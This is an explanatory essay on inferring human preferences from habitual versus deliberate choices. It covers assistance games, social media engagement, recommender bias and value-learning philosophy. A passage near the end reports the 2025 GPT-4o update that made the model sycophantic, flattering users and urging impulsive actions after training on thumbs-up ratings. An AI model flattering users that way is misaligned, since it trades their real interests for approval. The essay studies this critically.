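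If a person already knows what she wants and errs only at random, the robot can give her whatever she suggests most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long they interact. If she is still learning what she wants, this rule can fail forever. Chan and colleagues proved this for someone who always suggests the option that has been best so far. She may have bad luck with a good option and return to a worse one she knows. The robot then keeps giving her the worse one, and neither finds out that the good option is better.

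Ana would be in a similar position if her stomach healed after she had switched to tea. The assistant would keep bringing tea. But if she drank a single cup of coffee, now worth 10 again, coffee's cached value would rise from 5.8 to 6.2, above tea's 6, and she would start ordering coffee.

In the proof, the robot solves this by giving her every option now and then, but less and less often. Chan and colleagues also trained robots by trial and error in a variant where the robot either acts or lets the person act. Robots trained with learners first gave them a range of options, then watched what they chose, then kept to the option that seemed best. Robots trained with people who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage.

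The main simulations had 50 rounds and four options, each of which paid either 1 or nothing. This is how much a robot's help changed the total reward:

| How the person learns | Robot assumes the correct way of learning | Robot assumes she already knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
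| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that are good or still uncertain, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The second learner does badly alone, because she leaves a good option after a single failure. But she is the easiest to help, because each suggestion shows whether her last choice paid off. Someone who gave up coffee after one painful cup would likewise be a hasty experimenter and an informative one. (The last learner leaves almost no room for improvement, and Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss to their approximate training method.)

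These results are less reassuring than the 2020 paper's about getting the details of how a person learns wrong. For the four learners who had room to improve, a robot that assumed the wrong way of learning helped in only nine of 16 combinations of learner and assumed model. The learner in the first row gained only from a robot with the correct model, although a robot trained on that learner also helped the other three. Errors in the model may matter more for assistance than for inference, because a robot acting on a wrong model also changes what the person experiences next.

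All these people are simulated and respond to reward. The robot could infer nothing about the reward from a learner with a value-free habit.

### Learning how people act when the goal is known

Researchers can record what people do when the goal is known, rather than choosing a theory of behavior in advance. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero*, using Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The player builds a house from a blueprint, while an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. The assistant has to infer the design from the player's actions, and there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

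To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated player. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player as the helper, and compared eight models. These four rows summarize the comparison:

| Player | Error in predicting real players' actions when they build alone (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model that maximizes reward with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
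| Model that imitates the recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Model that combines imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | n/a | 80% |

The first model, which approximates the Boltzmann formula, predicted people worst and built much faster than they did. The imitator predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and it made slower progress than they did. Adding planning to the imitator corrected for this and reduced its accuracy only slightly, and these combined models generally produced the best assistants. Real players needed significantly fewer actions to build a house with the resulting assistant's help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

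Imitation also predicted people better when the model was given a player's earlier actions as well as the current state of the building. Laidlaw and colleagues note that such a model can represent a mixture of kinds of player. In principle, it could also represent a mixture of controllers, although people don't form much of a habit in a few sessions of an unfamiliar task.

Because the researchers assigned the goal by giving players a blueprint, they could attribute any departure from the best building plan to how people act rather than to what they want. This avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the players really tried to build the assigned house, which seems safe in a short experiment. The method can't be used the same way on Ana's mornings, because nobody knows in advance what she wants from them.

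Other researchers also fix the goal and infer the rest. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) set out a general framework in which the researcher chooses a family of decision processes, fixes some of its features and estimates others, such as how flexible a person's decisions are or how optimistic her beliefs are. They emphasize that the result depends on what the researcher chose to fix. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people attend to as they plan. Such a bias could make Ana's orders look habitual even if she plans carefully, because she might never notice the tea at the bottom of the menu.

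#### Simulated people with habits

Work on simulated people has begun to include habits explicitly. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built characters for virtual 3D environments that have a habitual controller, a goal-directed controller and an arbiter. They collected 571 everyday habits from earlier studies and datasets, each paired with a cue. A language model gives each character some of these habits, with strengths $H$ between 0 and 1. When a cue appears, the arbiter compares the habitual action with planned ones by calculating

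$$U(a) = w_G\,\bar Q(a) + (1 - w_G)\,H(a), \qquad w_G = \rho\,(1 - F)$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the planned value on a scale from 0 to 1, $\rho$ is the character's general tendency to plan, and $F$ is higher when she is stressed, depleted or mentally overloaded. The character takes the action with the highest $U$.

Suppose Ana has a $\rho$ of 0.7, a coffee habit of strength 0.8, and no tea habit. Her planned values are 0.2 for coffee and 0.6 for tea. On a calm morning, with $F$ at 0, coffee scores 0.38 and tea 0.42, so she orders tea. On a stressful morning, with $F$ at 0.3, coffee scores 0.51 and tea 0.29, so she orders coffee. Her preferences are the same on both mornings, so an observer who knows she is stressed should infer less about them from the coffee order.

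In a study with 94 participants, people found these characters' behavior more human-like than that of versions without habits. When they compared it with real human behavior, they chose the simulation as more human-like 43 percent of the time for written sequences of actions and 46 percent for videos. This is evidence that habits make behavior look more natural, but not that real habits have the same strengths or that people combine habit and planning by this formula. The designer of a simulated person knows which controller produced each action, while a person's assistant never does, so such characters would be useful for testing whether a method can recover the controller.

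### Data that could identify the controller

The most direct evidence would come from the same choice in different contexts. Suppose Ana orders coffee on 73 percent of mornings at her usual café and 12 percent of the time elsewhere. If habit plays no part elsewhere, the 12 percent implies that coffee is worth 2 to her. Her orders before the diagnosis show that her habit produces coffee 88 percent of the time. The assistant can then solve

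$$0.73 = (1-h) \times 0.12 + h \times 0.88$$

and find that habit selects about 80 percent of her orders at the café. The woman who always plans and values coffee at 8 would order it 73 percent of the time in both places. If Ana simply enjoys coffee more at her usual café, however, she could produce these numbers without any habit.

A new situation removes old cues, but it also gives Ana a reason to experiment. On her first visit to a café, she may try its mild roast to find out whether her stomach tolerates it. If so, her early choices there are weak evidence of what she prefers, for the reason Chan and colleagues give. Her later choices should be better evidence until she forms a new habit.

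Response time is easy to record, and *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) notes that including it makes estimates from decision-making models more reliable. Suppose that 80 percent of Ana's habitual orders are fast, against 30 percent of her planned ones, and the assistant starts by assuming that 80 percent of her orders are habitual. The probability it assigns to an order being habitual should then be 91 percent if the order is fast and 53 percent if it is slow. A fast coffee order then favors the higher value by only 1.1 to 1, and a slow one by 1.7 to 1.

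However, people also decide quickly when one option is clearly better, and Gershman and colleagues cite research in which observers took a fast decision as a sign of certainty. A fast coffee order could therefore come from a strong habit or a strong preference, and the assistant should learn less from it if it came from habit. Timing is more useful if the assistant compares Ana's speed on routine orders with her speed on orders she is known to have thought about.

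The assistant can also ask questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats conversation as an assistance game, in which the assistant needs a model of how a person's messages depend on what she wants. Answers are imperfect evidence. Suppose Ana would say "tea" 90 percent of the time if she preferred it, and 30 percent of the time if she didn't, because she thinks she ought to follow her doctor's advice. Answering "tea" then favors the lower value of coffee by 3 to 1, which is stronger evidence than five coffee orders at the café. It is probably better to ask her which drink she wants than whether she orders coffee from habit, since she may not know if it is a habit.

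In tests of that system, one language model simulates the user, and the assistant relies on a different model of the user. This mismatch makes the tests more realistic. Designers of mixture models could likewise test them on simulated people whose habits don't follow the assumed formula.

Finally, people sometimes restrict their own future choices. Peysakhovich mentions people who pay a personal trainer to get them out of bed at six in the morning, which would be pointless if they could rely on themselves to carry out their plans. If Ana asks her assistant to block coffee orders before noon, she shows what she wants and that she doesn't expect to act on it. She could also tell the assistant that her goal is to drink tea for the next two weeks. It could then use the coffees she orders anyway to estimate how often something other than planning controls her choice.

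## What platform data show about automatic and considered choices

Social media platforms infer what people want from what they do, and they do so for far more people than any personal assistant. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. To test whether people want whatever they engage with, researchers have compared people's automatic choices with their considered ones, but most of these studies can't tell whether an automatic choice came from habit, a cue or impatience.

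### Longer visits that are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a video app user as having an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. If a video appeals to system 1, the user automatically watches the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account the time the user is likely to waste. They compare the user to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will move it.

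Four quantities describe her visit:

- $v$ is the average value of a video to system 2 while she still wants to watch.
- $W$ is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time.
- $q$ is the probability, after each video, that she still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that a video appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*.

On average she wants $1/(1-q)$ videos and gains $v - W$ from each. After that she gains nothing from watching and loses $W$ per video, but she continues for another $p/(1-p)$ videos on average because system 1 keeps her there. The expected value and length of a visit are therefore

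$$\text{value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. With $v$ at 1.5, $W$ at 1 and $q$ at 0.9, more moreish videos affect her visits like this:

| Moreishness $p$ | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
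| 0.9 | None, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

If a platform kept making its videos more moreish, a user's visits would grow longer until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement always gives the user exactly zero value.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the app instead found videos so good that she wanted 14 of them, and none was moreish, her visit would be worth 7. The platform would see her watch 14 videos in either case, so it couldn't tell a visit worth 7 from one worth 1. This happens even though the platform in the model wants to make its users happy, because it can observe only how long they stay.

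Removing every tempting video can also leave Ana worse off, since tempting videos may be more enjoyable. Suppose $v$ rises with moreishness, so that $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. Ana's visit is then worth the most to her when $p$ is 0.5, where she watches 11 videos and the visit is worth 6. Engagement peaks at nearly 19 videos, when the visit is again worth nothing to her.

Ana's system 1 has no habits, because the chance that a video appeals to it doesn't depend on how often she has used the app. It behaves more like a response to a cue, or like impatience. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness leaves out a central part of addiction, the effect of past use on how much a person gets from later use. Like Peysakhovich, they treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones.

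### How much use comes from poor self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much social media use comes from self-control problems. Their 2020 experiment included about 2,000 American adults, covered six major platforms, and used two interventions to test for different things.

One intervention paid people for a limited time to use social media less. They continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that using it one week makes a person use it more the next. Another let people set limits on their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. Choosing to set such a limit suggests a self-control problem.

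The first result shows habit formation in the economist's sense, which means only that past use increases present use. A value-free habit would produce this result, because a break weakens the habit. But Ana might also use the app less after a break because she learned that she prefers reading at lunch. Or she might have lost track of a series she was following, which would give a planner less reason to open the app.

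Impatience is only one possible explanation for the second result. Ana might set a limit because she can't resist the next video, because notifications draw her in, or because she knows she opens the app out of habit.

Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. Habit and impulse can reinforce each other. Suppose Ana would plan 40 minutes a day, impulse adds 18, and each minute she spends today adds 0.3 minutes tomorrow. Her use settles at about 83 minutes a day, compared with 57 without impulse. Impulse therefore adds about 26 minutes a day, 18 directly and 8 through habit.

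The researchers also found signs that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. If so, Ana may set looser limits than she would if she understood her own behavior better. An assistant could still learn from her limits, but it shouldn't assume that she wants all the use they allow.

The estimate still appears in policy debates. In a brief for the Hamilton Project, a policy program at the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) say that digital addiction drives about one-third of social media use. But the brief relies on the 2020 experiment rather than new evidence, and both the platforms and people's daily routines may have changed since then.

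To decide which videos to recommend, a platform needs to know which choices are more automatic than others. Even an accurate average isn't enough, because discounting all viewing time by 31 percent would leave the ranking of videos unchanged.

### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms trained on more automatic choices with algorithms trained on less automatic ones. It looked at one consequence of acting automatically, favoring people from one's own group.

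In their first laboratory experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations. Each film came with a recommender's name, which the researchers assigned at random to suggest a race and a gender. They told some people they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others they had 15 minutes, which was plenty. When the name suggested someone from their own group, people without time pressure were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose the film, and people under time pressure were 3.1 points more likely.

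The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of users. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 positions higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices placed them about one position higher.

Ranking can exaggerate a small bias. Suppose two films are alike except for the recommender's name, and an algorithm predicts that 19 percent of users will choose the first and 18 percent the second. Despite the small difference, the algorithm puts the first film on top every time. People tend to look at the top of a list first, so the ranking can also bias their later choices further.

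A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives less support to the idea that haste causes the bias. Favoritism in the men's choices was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, neither reliably different from zero. The algorithms still favored the men's own group, by 1.9 positions after unhurried choices and 3.3 after hurried ones. This confirms that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices. But the hurried men were no more biased on average than the others, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two algorithms.

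Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people mostly react to quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users reported that they think harder about adding a friend. In the United States, the researchers asked 662 users how much they wanted to see each post near the top of their feeds. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see equally. Own-group posts in the lowest quarter of the preference scale ranked nearly as high as out-group posts in the next quarter. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

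The two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people make the choices behind them. The researchers also measured preferences differently for friend suggestions, asking users how familiar the suggested person was rather than how much they wanted to add them.

Habit probably doesn't explain the result of the film experiment, because nobody had practiced the task. The name may have been a cue that influenced people without their intending it. But planning could produce the same result, because people with little time have good reason to rely on a name, which is quicker to read than a review. So the experiment shows that hurried choices can be more biased, but not that a different controller made them.

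### Asking people what they want to see

If quick reactions mislead, a platform could ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues tested how much difference this would make. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

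Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations more than the most recent ones, so engagement was a slightly useful guide to what they wanted. But they valued the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations less than the most recent ones. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations more) and left readers angrier. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets by engagement.

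The researchers also built an alternative timeline for each user from the tweets she said she most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side, but it kept about as much hostility toward that side as before. Considered choices can therefore be biased too. By contrast, Agan and colleagues found that ranking Facebook content by what users said they wanted reduced the preference for their own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than other group preferences.

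The study covered only one moment for each user, and the alternative timeline could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had chosen. With more tweets to choose from, people might want to see civil tweets from their opponents. Answers to a survey about 20 tweets in a row may also be fairly automatic.

The audit doesn't explain why people engage with tweets they say they don't want. An angry tweet may act as a cue that provokes a reply. A man who argues with strangers every evening may do so from habit. Or he may deliberately read his opponents' tweets to learn what they think, even though he says in the survey that he dislikes them. Only in this last case would his engagement be good evidence that he wants the tweets.

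### Inferring value from return visits

Few users answer surveys, so Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose inferring what users value on reflection from data platforms already record, namely when people return. A session that only leaves a user craving more might bring her back within the hour, but its effect should soon fade, while a session she found valuable should make her more likely to return for days afterward.

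In their model, her expected rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is her usual rate, and the sum runs over her earlier visits, at times $t'$. For each visit, $\alpha_1$ rises with how moreish the content was and $\alpha_2$ with how much she valued it. These effects decay at rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ respectively, and the model assumes that the effect of moreishness fades faster.

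Suppose time is measured in days, $\beta_1$ is 4, $\beta_2$ is 1, and a visit has an $\alpha$ of 0.25 for both effects. Right after the visit, moreishness adds 1 visit a day to Ana's rate and value adds 0.25. A day later, moreishness adds 0.02 and value adds 0.09. So a return the next day is better evidence that Ana valued the visit than a return ten minutes later.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data and some further assumptions, the times of people's visits are enough to separate the two effects. In simulations, recommending items by the inferred value gave users as much value as possible, while recommending by engagement gave them roughly half as much when moreishness and value conflicted even slightly. But this was an easy test, because the simulated users followed the model the method assumed. One simulation also used about a million visits from a single user, or 280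 years of ten visits a day. Platforms could pool data from similar users, as the researchers suggest, but they would then learn less about each one.

Habit is a more serious problem for the method. It can't separate the two effects if they fade at the same rate, and it counts any lasting tendency to return as a sign of value. If Ana opens the app after lunch every day purely out of habit, she will keep returning long after she has stopped enjoying it, and the method will rate it as highly valuable to her. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive use, yet the experiment with temporary payments suggests that past use does have lasting effects. Return visits may therefore help distinguish value from a passing impulse, but not from a habit.

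As with Ana's coffee, a change of circumstances would give better evidence. A platform could stop sending notifications to some users for a few weeks and see who still came back, although some habits would probably survive such a small change.

### Thumbs-up feedback and flattery

Chat assistants also learn from quick reactions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

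OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models by scoring possible responses with several reward signals and adjusting the model to produce more of the responses that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

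Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but an invented example shows how such changes could favor flattery when combined. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 8. If user ratings count for 30 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 8.5 to 6.6. If two such changes together raise that share to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 7. OpenAI has not published how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

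OpenAI's tests with users didn't catch the problem, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

If Ana asks ChatGPT whether she should quit her job and it calls the idea brave, her thumbs-up may accurately show that the answer pleased her, but she can't yet know whether the advice was good. Neither habit nor poor self-control is needed to explain this. Impatience may make the problem worse if she cares more about feeling better now than about next year's rent, but even a patient person would be rating the answer too early.

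OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice whose results users can eventually judge. But if OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people keep coming back, it would have the same problem as the return-visit method, because Ana might keep consulting a flattering assistant out of habit.

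## Which system's values should count

Suppose Ana's assistant could look inside her head and see that her planning values coffee at 2 and tea at 6, that her cached value for coffee is still 10, and that the smell from the café draws her to the door. The assistant would no longer have to infer anything from her orders, but it would still have to decide which of these to act on.

Peysakhovich assumes that a person's true preferences are those of the slow, deliberate system, and so do Kleinberg and colleagues. This seems right for the coffee, because tea is now better for Ana and planning leads her to it. But Ana also phones her sister every Sunday, rarely thinking about whether to, because it is Sunday and because a photo on the fridge makes her want to. An assistant that considered only her planning might be right about the coffee but wrong about the phone call.

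### A utility function beneath the habits

Economists describe consistent preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that the person always picks the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. People's actual choices don't fit any such function. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the AI safety organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributed this to planning, cached values and Pavlovian responses, which all contribute to choices and often conflict. He suggested that planning alone might reveal a consistent "hidden" utility function that represents what people really value.

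He thought that on reflection he might accept the model-based system's preferences as his values and reject the other two systems' outputs as approximations that save computation. This was a first impression, and he acknowledged that nobody knew whether the model-based system uses a consistent utility function.

The idea would simplify a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the same organization, that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the simplification because it made a hard problem so much easier. He could imagine someone pointing out afterward that "love and friendship were actually in the other two".

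Ana's phone call shows how that could happen. Suppose a call does her 5 units of good over the following months. When she plans her evening, she looks only a few days ahead and values the call at 2 and a film at 3. Seeing the photo of her sister raises the pull of calling to 4, so she calls. An assistant that discarded her reaction to the photo would recommend the film. One reader of Muehlhauser's proposal argued more generally that natural selection has only acted on the behavior that all three systems produce together, so we have no reason to trust any one of them alone.

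Another reader worried that people might get much of their enjoyment from instinctive and Pavlovian actions, so they could want a world designed around their plans and then not enjoy living in it. Muehlhauser replied that on reflection we would want our minds redesigned so that we enjoyed getting what we want. That would remove the conflict, but it isn't an option for an assistant that has to help Ana this week.

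Even in the coffee example, planning can fail if it relies on false beliefs. If Ana blames her pain on stress, she will keep planning to order coffee, but her cached value for ordering it will fall with each painful cup, whatever she thinks the cause is. In this case she would do better to rely on her cached values.

Planning also seems unlikely to be consistent, even when the other systems don't interfere. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described the results as lives saved, 72 percent of people chose the program that would certainly save 200. When they described the same results as deaths, only 22 percent chose it. The questions were written, and people could think about them. An automatic reaction to words like "saved" and "die" may explain part of the reversal. If so, automatic reactions also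 affect answers that look deliberate, and getting people to think would not easily isolate the hidden function.

### Testing a target by the life it would lead to

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin asks more generally which kind of value an AI system should learn if it is supposed to learn what people value. People choose things, desire them, judge them to be good, take pleasure in them, and store values for them that they are not aware of.

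He tests a measure by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. As a rough guide he uses the goods that some philosophers list as parts of a good life, such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. He is also wary of any measure on which life in the Experience Machine scores highly. The machine is Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives a person any experiences she likes while nothing real happens to her.

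Butlin applies the test to the innate reward function, which is more basic than either planning or habit. The reward function in Ana's example assigns numbers to coffee and tea, but Butlin's is an inborn disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purposes of learning. It covers food, injury, illness and some kinds of social contact, while people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. It is appealing because it doesn't depend on the circumstances of a person's learning, as her other values do.

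A life with a lot of innate reward might be quite good. It would include enough to eat, little physical suffering and, if people need real relationships to get much reward from company, good relationships. It would also include knowledge and new abilities if, as some researchers think, making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

The reasons for doubt are at least as strong. The brain produces its own reward signals from what it perceives, so a person with electrodes in the right place might have a highly rewarding life. If pleasure and reward are the same thing, life in the Experience Machine would also be highly rewarding. And the brain's different learning systems may not share one reward function, in which case there is no single reward function to use as the target.

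This last problem determines whether Ana's two values for coffee are estimates of the same reward. Daw and colleagues assumed that planning and habit pursue the same reward. If so, her two values differ only because one is out of date, and we should use the better-informed one. But suppose her habit learns only from the first few minutes after each cup, before the pain starts. Her habit would then learn from a reward of 10 after every cup, and no amount of experience would bring the two values together. It would make no sense to ask which one correctly estimates her reward, because each would correctly estimate a different reward.

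This target would also neglect her attachment to her sister if particular friendships are learned and only certain kinds of contact are innately rewarding. An assistant that served only the innate reward function would have no reason to prefer her sister to a charming stranger who provided the same contact.

#### Why she wants it

De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that inverse reinforcement learning would not find the innate reward function. It would recover a person's overall preferences, which combine her basic likes and dislikes with her beliefs about what leads to what. If Miriam gets a flu shot, a simple method might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu.

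He proposes calculating the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is how good the outcome is in itself. Each $\text{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is the difference that $o$ makes to the person's expected value by changing how likely she thinks some other outcome $x_i$ is.

Suppose Ana values a cup of coffee in itself at 10 and stomach pain at −10. She believes coffee causes the pain 80 percent of the time and that she would have none without it. The impact is −8, so coffee's total value is 2. If she instead blames stress, she dislikes the pain just as much but thinks it is equally likely with or without coffee, so the impact is 0 and coffee's total value is 10.

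An assistant that had inferred only the total would take these for two women with different tastes. One that had inferred the parts could tell that Ana would choose tea if she knew what caused the pain. It could also predict that she would want to avoid other things that hurt her stomach, including some she has never had the chance to refuse. In De Font-Reaulx's example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if we have never seen him run from one.

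That is an advantage over treating preferences as a list. However, the method infers one value from another through a person's beliefs, and a value-free habit involves neither values nor beliefs. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI should help a person who smokes only because he wrongly thinks it is nearly harmless to do what he wants, or what he would want if he knew the truth.

### Values that outlive their source

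Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also thinks a ranking of preferences leaves out too much, first because it can't represent inner conflict. In one test, young children get the treats on whichever tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats even though they understand the rule, so they end up with two, but we would not want to conclude that they prefer two.

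A ranking also doesn't help when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner owned all the air above his land. After the airplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. Judges could see that landowners would lose little and travelers would gain a great deal, but only because they had some idea why people care about owning land. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred to own the air would have had no way to decide.

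Sotala proposes that values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the concepts themselves come to feel good or bad. The feeling conveys the brain's estimate of future reward. On this view, "my sister" is one of Ana's values because, after years of good experiences with her sister, Ana feels warmth at the thought of her before doing any reasoning. Like a cached value, this estimate is learned, but it belongs to a concept that Ana can think about and use in new situations, so it can influence her plans as well as her routines.

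Some of these values lose their appeal once they stop leading to the original reward, while others stay attractive for their own sake. This seems true of people, and it poses a problem for the usual definition of habit. Suppose Ana first made friends with a colleague because he gave her a lift to work. He has since sold his car, but she still has lunch with him every week. Her lunches would count as a habit in an outcome devaluation test with the lift as the outcome. But nobody would advise her assistant to treat the friendship as an outdated estimate of a lift's value.

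To tell the two apart, we need to know more than whether the behavior outlasted its reward. Sotala suggests giving priority to what people like over what they merely "want", since wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. Ana's lunches would then count because she enjoys them. Her coffee would also count if she still enjoys it, though it would have to be weighed against the pain. If she now drinks it without pleasure, it would count for little. Sotala calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it probably needs at least one exception for things people care about but don't enjoy, such as sitting with a dying parent.

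As a safeguard, Sotala also suggests that before the AI acts on a person's values, it should use them to judge its own action. If Ana would be appalled at an assistant that altered her brain to make her happier with less, the assistant shouldn't do that, however much reward she would get. But he would allow an assistant to nudge a person toward values that are easier to satisfy, provided she would approve of the nudging by her present values. This gives a lot of weight to values that the assistant has only inferred.

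He concedes that his account doesn't yet explain why people act against what they want on reflection, or how several learning systems in one brain would fit into it. The account therefore gives a reason not to discard learned feelings, but no way to settle a conflict between those feelings and a plan.

### One signal behind every want

In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain assigns every thought a single number, its *valence*. If Ana thinks "I'll get up" and the valence is positive, the thought stays and she probably gets up. If it is negative, another thought replaces it. In his account, careful reflection works the same way, because it consists of more thoughts, each with its own valence. The brain would therefore value a wish for justice on the same scale as a wish to sit down.

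Valence ultimately comes from innate drives, such as those concerned with pain, hunger and being liked. The brain also learns to guess the valence of a thought from its past experience with similar thoughts. Byrnes suggests that, as a rough approximation, the guess for a whole thought is a weighted average over its parts, so it depends on what the person is paying attention to. Suppose the smell and warmth of coffee are worth +4 to Ana and the pain is worth −6:

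| Share of attention on the smell and warmth | Share on the pain | Valence of "I'll have a coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +2 |
| 30% | 70% | −3 |

She orders coffee in the first row and something else in the second, though her likes, dislikes and beliefs are the same on both mornings. If this is roughly right, one evaluating system produced both orders, so it makes little sense to ask whether either came from the system that holds her real values.

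Byrnes, though, would find out someone's values by asking them and writing down the answer, so he would not call the numbers in the table Ana's values. He thinks these answers differ systematically from what people desire. When Ana says "I'm giving up coffee", the thought that has to have positive valence is mainly the thought of saying so, including how it makes her look to other people and to herself. The coffee she will miss tomorrow has little effect on that valence. People can therefore sincerely profess values that have little influence on what they do.

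Ana desires coffee and values her health, and she may also dislike wanting coffee, like the smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. An assistant that served only her professed values would have a fairly clear reason to bring her tea. But its picture of her would be flattering and incomplete, because few people would mention silly films if asked about their values, though most would miss them if they were gone.

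When someone proposed that human values simply are valence, a critic replied that this was the wrong level of description. We usually use "a person's values" to mean patterns in her tastes, intentions and loyalties. "Ana values her sister" sums up years of phone calls, worries and birthday presents, and no single brain reading could confirm or refute it. The proposer granted that the higher level matters but thought we also need to know how the brain produces those patterns.

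The critic seems right about the meaning of the word, and Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. He compares valence to atoms, which make up bacteria, though understanding atoms isn't enough to understand everything about bacteria. An assistant should therefore look for what stays the same across Ana's moods and circumstances. The two rows of the table would then be two observations of one woman who likes coffee and has a sore stomach.

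On his account, reflection may not reveal one true set of preferences, however long a person thinks. If Ana comes to like a certain way of thinking, such as trusting her gut, that affects all her later reflection. She could end up with different values depending on which thoughts came first, or cycle between values without settling on any.

### What people learn from their own habits

A stronger defense of habit would show that it contains information a planner lacks. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) offers one, starting from behavior most psychologists regard as a failing. People who have already acted often make up beliefs and desires that would have justified the action, and then adopt them. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen between two vacation destinations. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like Greece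 more.

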